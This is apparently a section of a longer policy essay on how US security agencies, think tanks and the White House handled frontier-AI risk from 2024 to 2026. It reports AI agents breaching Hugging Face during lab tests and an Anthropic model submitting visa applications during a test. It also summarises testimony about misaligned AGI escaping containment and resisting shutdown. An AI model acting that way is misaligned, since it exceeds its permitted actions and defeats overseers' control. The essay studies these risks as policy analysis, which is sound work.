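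1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had to consult NIST, among others.
2. They also had to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it and so counts as a "covered frontier model". He consults the White House's cyber and science advisers, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. NIST does not appear in this list.
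3. A developer may ask whether a model that it is still building will qualify. It cannot easily find out for itself, since the tests are secret and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".
4. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The purpose is to let the operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a tool of the same strength.

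The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release, so the government may see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. Elsewhere in the order, Trump said that operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could pool and rank the software flaws that AI finds.

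The procedure includes no step for responding to a bad test result. Trump set no standard that a model must meet, and a separate clause bars officials from treating the section as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit. If the NSA found that a model could break into a power company's network, it could warn the developer and the power company, but it could not use this order to delay the release.

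Trump justified the scheme in terms of both security and competition. He wrote that advanced AI "make[s] our Nation stronger" but raises "new national security considerations", and that the government would pursue a cybersecurity effort that serves national security and "our global AI dominance". In this account, thieves of American technology and foreign or criminal hackers threaten the United States, a view that supporters of faster AI development could fully accept.

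Three days later Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service quotes its requirement that AI systems in national-security use be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Neither June document goes much further than this on the problem of control. The Service also quotes an instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The agencies that test new models for danger are therefore also eager to use them. This need not corrupt the tests, since users want to know about faults, but an agency that hopes to use a model's hacking skills has mixed feelings about a developer removing them.

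### What the security agencies gain, and what they cannot see

The order was a gain for people who want governments to examine models before release. An administration that had abolished Biden's scheme, and that thought most AI rules helped China, accepted early testing once it saw testing as cyber defence. The NSA is also a better judge of some things than a standards agency, because it knows how real attacks work and can compare a model's methods with secret techniques. But the arrangement that replaced Biden's compulsory reporting duty is voluntary.

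The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could escape examination if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or there is too little time to find the risks. Its analysts compare covered models to lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses and whose export states control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The comparison makes the order seem stricter than it is, because exporters of such lasers need a licence and Trump ruled out licences for models.

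The scheme may not be fully voluntary in practice. The German technology site heise online, in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, describes the developers as "voluntold", meaning appointed as volunteers. That seems partly fair. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers know that the government can use other powers. This kind of case-by-case pressure gives a company a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, but it does not establish what counts as safe enough.

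Secrecy keeps useful details from attackers and stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on the test questions. These reasons apply less clearly to the number of models tested or the names of developers that refuse, and the British institute publishes at least general trends. With a secret threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has set it so high that almost nothing qualifies. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that if federal computers hold confidential details of many advanced models, they become an attractive target.

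The NSA's tests cover only cyber capabilities, which is their most serious limitation for anyone worried about loss of control. A model well below the hacking threshold may still give useful help with a biological weapon, a danger CAISSI covers in its unclassified work on a small budget. Loss of control is not covered elsewhere in the same way. The NSA's tests, like the British network test, can show that a system has skills it would need to escape, but they do not measure whether it has any tendency to try.

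The window also opens too late for this danger. It opens when a developer is preparing to release a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them. A developer that uses its strongest system only internally might never reach the point of government review. The order's section on crime has a similar gap. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which assumes a person did the breaking in.

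In July, the Congressional Research Service said the order continued "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. Its analysts used "safety" for things such as building human values into AI systems, and "security" for things such as protecting AI from outside threats like cyber-attacks. Under those definitions, a system that attacks outsiders on its own initiative is a safety problem, and the government had been moving away from safety. The analysts were right to write "apparent", though, because the White House began to move back toward safety within three months.

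They also found no clear source of money for the work. Trump told agencies to pay for it from existing funds, and the Treasury's 2027 budget request included no specific funding for the clearinghouse. The NSA may be able to afford a lot of testing, but its budget is classified too.

### A new official word for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers as far as the law allows, and they "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. Hindustan Times printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It reports that the change was meant to improve the technology's image, and cites a poll in which 71% of Americans wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data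 centre in their community.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had, so the term covers programs that sort job applications and chatbots on government websites. Researchers use superintelligence to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, and many of their warnings are only about that kind of AI. American officials now lack a separate official word for it. If a scientist tells an agency that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the statement becomes, under the official definition, an implausible claim about all AI.

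This order gave the institute its third name, moving "Innovation" ahead of "Standards". The institute's remit did not change. The government's public website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the message that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it.

### The White House accord

Trump signed the terminology order on the same day as an agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fills a single page and is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promised four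 layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company repairs any faults.

The accord is weak as law, but it covers more than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical threats, and it applies during training as well as deployment, so the controls can start before a developer plans a release. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways", which describes loss of control quite well without using the term. The word "alignment" had also returned to a document signed by the president.

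The weakness is that nobody outside the companies decides what the controls must achieve. RedState, a conservative site that welcomed the accord, published *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) by a sympathetic writer with 30 years' experience in the regulated drug and medical device industry. He could not find out what the standards would be, but was sure there would have to be some. Without a standard, an auditor can confirm little more than that a company did what it said it would do.

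### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, American intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Their chief now coordinates AI policy overall. His three deputies are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

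Clayton had told CNBC a few days earlier that "super intelligence is a national security issue". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he concluded the United States should not pause, because other countries would carry on. He went further on his appointment, telling the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high", a remark repeated in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with the other risks. This is a clear example of race-compatible rhetoric, because it treats every danger of AI as another reason to move faster.

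He also offered a more reassuring comparison, saying that the government promoted both flying and safety when aviation came to America, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission promoted both investment and investor protection when he ran it. Both examples count against the approach he was defending, because aircraft makers need the government's approval before they can sell a new design, and companies that sell shares to the public must by law disclose their accounts.

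The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, is to lead the study. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Control, which is outside CAISSI's remit and which the June order hardly addresses, is therefore now on the agenda of a body led by the head of American intelligence.

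Michael is to design a system for laboratories to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House, as quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director are responsible for the accord.

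Its leaders had to deal early on with an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning to all companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The AI system had plainly done something it should not have done, but the complaint was about how the company had handled it. That is a sensible place to start, because a government cannot study incidents it never hears of. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

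Democrats in Congress made a related criticism. The Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan said the plan lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority, and that her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce protections or publicity. Because the task force was set up by presidential announcement, a president could also end it that way.

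The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which will be the main point of contact with Clayton's. Its founding memorandum is narrower. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the aim is to protect American leadership against "misuse of SI" by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law. This emphasis is natural because prosecutors need a defendant, but it means that the part of the government with the strongest legal powers is again focused on human misuse.

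By early December, the public results of Clayton's task force were mainly statements about meetings. The most specific statement followed a meeting on 3 December with the six companies that had signed the accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The auditors are due a month before the standards, and each company will apparently write its own standards.

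The White House used the same statement to calm a separate worry about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In it, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in this area "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to give Trump a report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its charter, as Hindustan Times describes it from press reports, the task force is also to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government when someone breaches their systems or bypasses their safeguards.

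## Reports that brought loss of control to defence and foreign-policy officials

Other American bodies had heard loss of control described as a defence problem before Clayton's task force did. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs civil servants on AI, published a report that the State Department had paid for. A year later Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, described five problems to a Senate subcommittee. Gladstone wanted Congress to license AI development and ban the largest training runs, whereas Mitre mainly wanted officials to start planning.

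### A report for the weapons bureau

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, began briefing American officials on the risks of AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed that the risks were serious but thought another department was responsible. Late that year the brothers found a receptive office, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. The brothers' company, Gladstone, won the $250,000 contract the next month.

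The brothers wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had been Gladstone's chief executive. They spent more than a year speaking to over 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, experts in weapons and computer security, and staff at cloud companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They delivered the 247-page report to the department in February 2024.

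Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) described two dangers in *Defense in Depth*. The first is weaponization, in which somebody uses AI to carry out a catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attack. The second is loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. They attributed both dangers to the race among AI companies, which rewards spending on capability ahead of safety and security. If a company's security is poor, a thief may steal its best model and turn it into a weapon. Neglecting safety may lead the company to lose control of the model itself. The spread of powerful chips and models makes both dangers more likely.

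Pairing loss of control with the risk of theft made it easier for a weapons bureau to take up. An official who thought runaway AI far-fetched could still support limits on chips and models because he feared theft. But he could also address theft and ignore loss of control, even though a model secured against theft may still act against its owner's instructions.

Harris and colleagues also used language that suited the bureau. They described risks as "WMD-like" in scale, and their executive summary mentioned human extinction only in a footnote, though journalists soon put it in headlines. They measured safety in "breakout" time, the arms-control term for how long a country would need to make material for a bomb. For AI, it meant how long someone would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. Their example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4,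 even under worst-case assumptions.

### Compute limits and a licensing agency

Harris and colleagues proposed five "lines of effort", which would start with executive action and end with treaties:

1. Over one to three years, the president would impose temporary safeguards on developers, tighten export controls, and set up an observatory and an interagency task force.
2. Agencies would train staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
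3. The government would pay for safety standards and for alignment research, including methods that would still work on artificial general intelligence (AGI).
4. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and grant licences. It would also pass civil and criminal liability laws and define emergency powers.
5. The United States would seek safeguards in international law, an international agency to verify them, and joint controls on the supply of chips.

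The fourth line was the most disputed. The new agency would ban training models above a set level of computing power and require developers to get permission above a lower level. It could raise the limits as evidence of safety improved. Harris and colleagues also wanted the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares most of the worries in the Gladstone report but thought its thresholds were far too strict. In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024) took the illustrative ban to begin at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Forecasters put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the ban would have covered a model already on sale. Even the reporting duty in Biden's order began at 10²⁶ operations. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁷, a hundred times the example, was the lowest realistic level for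 a ban. Edouard Harris replied that the figures showed how to calculate a threshold and were not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that readers would treat the figures as a proposal anyway.

Any fixed threshold also weakens over time, because as algorithms improve, models need less computing power to reach the same ability. Harris and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that the agency consider blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. They conceded that this could hurt American companies and might prove impossible.

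### What the interviews could prove

The report's first page carried a disclaimer that its views were not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. Calling the report "government-commissioned" was therefore accurate, but it did not mean that anyone in government had accepted its conclusions.

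Mowshowitz agreed with most of the conclusions but thought the report would fail to convince an informed sceptic. Its evidence that laboratories could not contain their systems consisted of quotations from three people out of some 200, and a sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own laboratory unprepared. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked direct evidence either way on the size of the risk from loss of control, and relied on theory instead. Some of the people they consulted put the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2024 alone at between 4% and 20%. None occurred that year, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest left an 80% chance of no catastrophe.

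A source described a major laboratory testing newly improved agents without monitoring or controls, even though it did not understand their abilities well. Mowshowitz thought the danger at the time was probably minimal but the precedent was very bad. The anecdote looks stronger now than it did then, because the Hugging Face breach two years later also began during a laboratory's tests of its own agents.

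He also noticed that Harris and colleagues dealt only with control that people lose because alignment fails, and ignored the possibility that competition leads people to hand over power willingly. They also did not answer what he considered the best argument against their plan, that governments regulate badly and that Congress would not pass the careful scheme as written. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats.

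The most ambitious proposals were not adopted. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that a legal ceiling on training was extremely unlikely "absent some kind of exogenous shock". The Hugging Face breach was arguably such a shock, but the United States still had no licensing agency in December 2026. The State Department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list. Some of the milder proposals now have counterparts, such as the White House task force and its planned system for early warning from laboratories, though the breach explains these better than a report from two years earlier.

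Gladstone AI had more success getting officials to listen. In a company press release in June 2024, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited Gladstone with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT appeared. His endorsement deserves some caution because it appeared in the company's own publicity, but it describes the kind of access that people giving general warnings about risks to humanity had rarely gained.

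### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, which gave defence officials five reasons to care. Mitre presented the paper's argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers "at the touch of a button".

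1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage, for example a cyber attack that finds so many weaknesses at once that the victim cannot strike back.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI could change what makes a country powerful. It might favour large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that search. Here the winner might be the country that adopts AGI best, even if another country invents it.
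3. Empowered nonexperts. A "malicious mentor" could take an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build one is not the same as building it, but agents may increasingly help with the practical work too.
4. Artificial entities. An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage, alongside states and armed groups.
5. Instability. Countries racing for AGI might start a war that none of them wanted. A government could attack because it believed that a rival was close to a decisive lead, even if the rival was not.

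Only the fourth problem is about the AI system's own conduct. In the others, the danger comes from governments or individuals who have the technology or fear that someone else will soon get it. The fifth is still an unusual thing to tell a defence committee, because it means the country's own race for an advantage is part of the threat.

### Misalignment as a contingency

Mitre described a software engineering problem, under "artificial entities", in terms a military planner would recognise. He began with a system that can program well enough to "break out of the box" and operate across the internet. Such a system might be misaligned, and in the extreme case its goals would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Planners already ask what any foreign actor wants, what it can do and how to respond to it, and they can ask the same questions about such a system.

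Officials can also prepare for loss of control without agreeing on how likely it is, just as armies plan for many wars they do not expect to fight. Officials could decide in advance who would detect an escaped AI system, who could order a data centre to shut down, and which foreign governments to call.

The drawback is that such a plan begins after something has gone wrong in a laboratory the Pentagon does not control. Treating the system as an "actor" may also lead officials to favour familiar tools such as deterrence, though nobody knows whether threats would influence an AI system.

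Mitre's written statement explained loss of control in terms of misalignment and resistance to shutdown, citing Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony. The official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows that Mitre's opening remarks to the two senators present described an AGI beyond human control but left out that explanation.

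Mitre suggested that the Pentagon check its forthcoming National Defense Strategy against the five problems. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre said national-security staff should learn what current AI can do, since private companies are building it. They should also install it on suitable computers and networks and give operators access, so that they could experiment with military uses. Mitre also said the government should plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

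The tasks conflict. The experiments were to include a search for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and a rival finding one is the first of Mitre's five dangers. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

The subcommittee he addressed was already focused on adopting AI quickly. It had just come from a closed session with Cyber Command and the Pentagon's research agency and AI office. Its Republican chairman, Mike Rounds, opened the public hearing by asking how the Pentagon could use AI faster, and warned that the United States could soon be trying to catch up with China. The next witness, Dan Tadross of the data company Scale AI, said that China led in data and had caught up in algorithms, and called for AI to reach American forces "at an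 unprecedented pace". The senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen, spoke of a world "without guardrails" but also wanted to avoid holding back innovation.

Press coverage reflected these priorities. The Washington Times (2025) led with wonder weapons, though it explained the risk of a misaligned AGI further down. *Senate panel sees opportunity for accelerating use of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2025) described a search for legislation to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI against Chinese cyber attacks. Mitre had put loss of control on a defence committee's record, but as one item in a hearing on how to adopt AI faster.

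### How much evidence each request needed

Gladstone gave officials a stronger warning than RAND did. Harris and colleagues called the danger urgent and growing, and thought that advanced systems might turn against people by default if developers kept using current methods. Mitre claimed only that AGI was plausible and that its consequences were serious enough to plan for. He described what "might" or "could" happen and gave no probabilities. RAND noted that his testimony was not a research publication.

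Mitre's lower standard was reasonable because he was asking for less. A contingency plan takes some staff time, and little is lost if AGI never arrives. A ban on training enforced by criminal law could cost companies billions and delay useful products, so Congress was entitled to ask Gladstone for more than anonymous anecdotes. Harris and colleagues argued that if a loss of control cannot be reversed, a government that waits for proof will act too late. That is a good reason for some precaution, but it doesn't show how strict the precaution should be.

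Plausibility is also a limited standard, because all five of Mitre's problems meet it equally and it doesn't help a planner divide money among them. An official who prefers wonder weapons can spend nearly everything on them and still claim to have followed Mitre's advice. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) likewise called for steps to "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", two aims that will sometimes compete for the same budget.

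### Beall's case for acceleration and altruism

Beall had left Gladstone by the time its report came out, to start a political fund called Americans for AI Safety. It aimed to get a safety law through Congress by the end of 2024, and failed. In May 2025 he gave a talk to technologists that makes probably the clearest defence of speaking to security officials in their own terms. (He took a similar message to a House committee the next month.)

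Beall (2025) argued in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that his audience had been wrong to avoid Washington. Many people worried about AI had stayed away because they feared that officials who understood AGI would rush to build it. As a result, he said, many in Washington did not know AGI might be close. He proposed an alliance "between acceleration and altruism", in which the country would build AI quickly for its defence and also work to keep it under human control.

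He based this on a distinction between two races. In the first, the United States is competing with China for economic and military power, and he wanted the United States to dominate. In the second, humanity is racing to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe", he said. His strategy had three parts.

- Protect: tighter export controls, better security at AI laboratories, limits on releasing powerful weights, and military deterrence. Beall also put alignment research here, with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, along with shutdown mechanisms that an AI system could not override.
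- Promote: faster military adoption, fewer rules, more power stations and data centres, and sales of American AI to allies.
- Prepare: openness between laboratories and government, classified tests for both weaponization and loss of control, warning signs of foreign AGI programmes, and a treaty with China. If AGI threatened the constitutional order, the government might have to nationalise its development.

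There is a good case for treating AI risk as a national-security issue. Security agencies have money, secure networks and people whose job is to think about future disasters. They can protect a laboratory against foreign spies far better than its own staff can. The Harris brothers' early briefings also suggest that a danger shared by everyone can easily be left without an office responsible for it, and that a security bureau may be the first to take that responsibility.

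The approach may also make restraint easier to accept. A president whom nobody suspects of being weak on China has more room to sign an agreement with it, and Beall thought Trump might be uniquely placed to do so. An AI treaty would also need defence and intelligence officials to help check whether the other side was complying. Beall said that nobody in Washington could build advanced AI that people could reliably steer, and that a race for AGI with China could only be "survived", warnings that few officials would have listened to from someone who also wanted to cut the defence budget.

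Avoiding security officials would not have stopped them from thinking about AI. The senators at the hearing where Mitre testified already had a firm view of the competition with China, and without witnesses like him they would have had only that view.

### One government asked to speed up and to restrain

Beall's approach is difficult because the same government, and often the same department, would have to both advance AI and restrain it. Under "promote", military AI projects that took months should take days, but under "prepare", the government would need time to test systems for loss of control. An officer with a deadline for fielding a system has a reason to treat a worrying test result as a delay.

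The United States has tried something similar before with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because critics thought the commission had put promotion first. Military experience is less discouraging. The armed forces built nuclear weapons quickly and also fitted them with locks against unauthorised use, and American governments later negotiated limits on them. But unlike a warhead, which does nothing until somebody uses it, a capable AI system can cause trouble while its developers are still testing it.

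The two races use the same chips and companies, and often the same models, so it would be hard to speed up one and restrain the other, as Beall might say he wanted. A system that writes code well is useful to Cyber Command, but it also helps a laboratory build its successor. Data centres built to stay ahead of China can also be used to train the kind of system that Beall feared. He also suggested that the United States might need 20 more agreements like its deal to supply AI technology to the United Arab Emirates. With strict security, these might keep allies away from Chinese suppliers, but they would also spread the computing power that any treaty would have to monitor.

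Beall did not say who would decide when the two aims conflicted, or who could overrule a commander or company that wanted to continue. His strategy would be much stronger with an independent body that could stop a project. Without one, politicians can adopt only the parts they like. Export controls and faster procurement have many supporters in Congress, while a treaty with China and nationalisation have few. Much of the talk is therefore compatible with continuing the race, even though Beall plainly meant it as a warning about where the race could end.

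### Planning for loss of control by 2026

Research institutes turned some of these warnings into exercises. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the president, and recommended a response to an imagined AI crisis. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists in international security, took up Mitre's fifth problem. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI.

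On 26 March 2025, the day after Mitre testified to the Senate, the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the workshop. The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers share the lead. The scenarios ranged from a stall in progress to a "Rogue ASI", one or more superintelligent systems that nobody can control.

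For that last case, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended international cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system. They cited the Harris brothers and Mitre but went further than Mitre, whose contingency plan starts once a system has escaped. Although their document was about national security, they described the threat as one to humanity. The idea of stopping everyone may be easier to accept in Canada than in Washington because Canada is not a contender to build the first superintelligence.

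By July 2026 some planners no longer treated AI accidents as rare. RAND (2026) suggested that damaging incidents might become a persistent feature of life with advanced AI, and that countries should judge the technology by its benefits net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. This is a sensible correction to planning for one dramatic escape, but it could also make officials more tolerant of small failures that are warnings of a larger one.

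Security specialists were more worried than the 2025 hearing might suggest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 111 practitioners answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly before the Hugging Face breach. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They still ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat to national security. Among those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they personally found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

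The sample was not typical of the armed forces, since more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, supported the survey. The answers also varied too widely for the 33% to serve as a forecast. Still, the results weaken the idea that people in national security only want AI to go faster, because the respondents already leaned towards caution when balancing speed against safety.

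Their more practical complaint was that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of lost control. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 26% thought this difficult or impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up. In a foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, called for independent capacity to test AI systems inside and outside government. Testers would first need to know what to measure, and the institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) had listed metrics for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement as still missing.

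## Proposals to race for superintelligence or to deter it

Beall wanted the United States to win a race with China and keep control of what it built. Three American proposals from the year before his talk disagreed about whether anyone should try to win such a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States must build superintelligence first. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme to race for AGI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers should deter one another from trying to build superintelligence first, by threatening to sabotage any project that came close.

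### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner published his views as a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The argument for racing, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, has four premises:

1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and could even allow its owner to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.
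2. China can compete. It can make adequate chips, it builds power stations much faster than the United States, and it can steal algorithms and model weights from poorly guarded American laboratories.
3. No treaty would hold. If a lead of a few months might become permanent, each side has too much to gain from cheating.
4. A close race is the most dangerous way to build superintelligence. With a lead of two months, a country has no time for caution. With two years, it can stop for six months to work on alignment and still be ahead.

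He concluded that the United States must win by a wide margin and, once victory was certain, should offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called this claim "not normative, but descriptive".

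In his fourth premise, Aschenbrenner uses the danger of losing control as a reason to go faster now. This makes some sense, because a developer with time to spare can delay, but somebody has to decide to use that time. He imagined officials facing this decision. Alignment tests look ambiguous, and they are considering delaying the next training run by three months when spies report that China has stolen the weights. He wanted a government chain of command to make such decisions, but admitted that he was not confident it would be competent.

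*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies other weaknesses in Aschenbrenner's argument. He seemed to assume that China would not attack before the United States had built superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. He feared that superintelligence would make dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also help a dictator in the United States. His military premise is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

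The essays' forecasts have had mixed success. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions that had specific dates, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response he expected. In December 2026 the American government was still relying on voluntary promises from separate companies. His deadline for the government project is a year or two away, so that prediction could still prove correct.

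### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and that the Pentagon give the program priority. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive field and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

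The commissioners argued mainly from competition with China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) describes the aim as outpacing China in its attempt at technological supremacy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

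These premises are too weak to support the conclusion. Close competition across many technologies does not show that China has a crash programme for AGI, and building AGI first helps only if the winner can use it. The recommendation to acquire AGI also omits any requirement that someone be able to control it, although a machine that outthinks everyone at every task would be hard to supervise. Aschenbrenner at least wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety.

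### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

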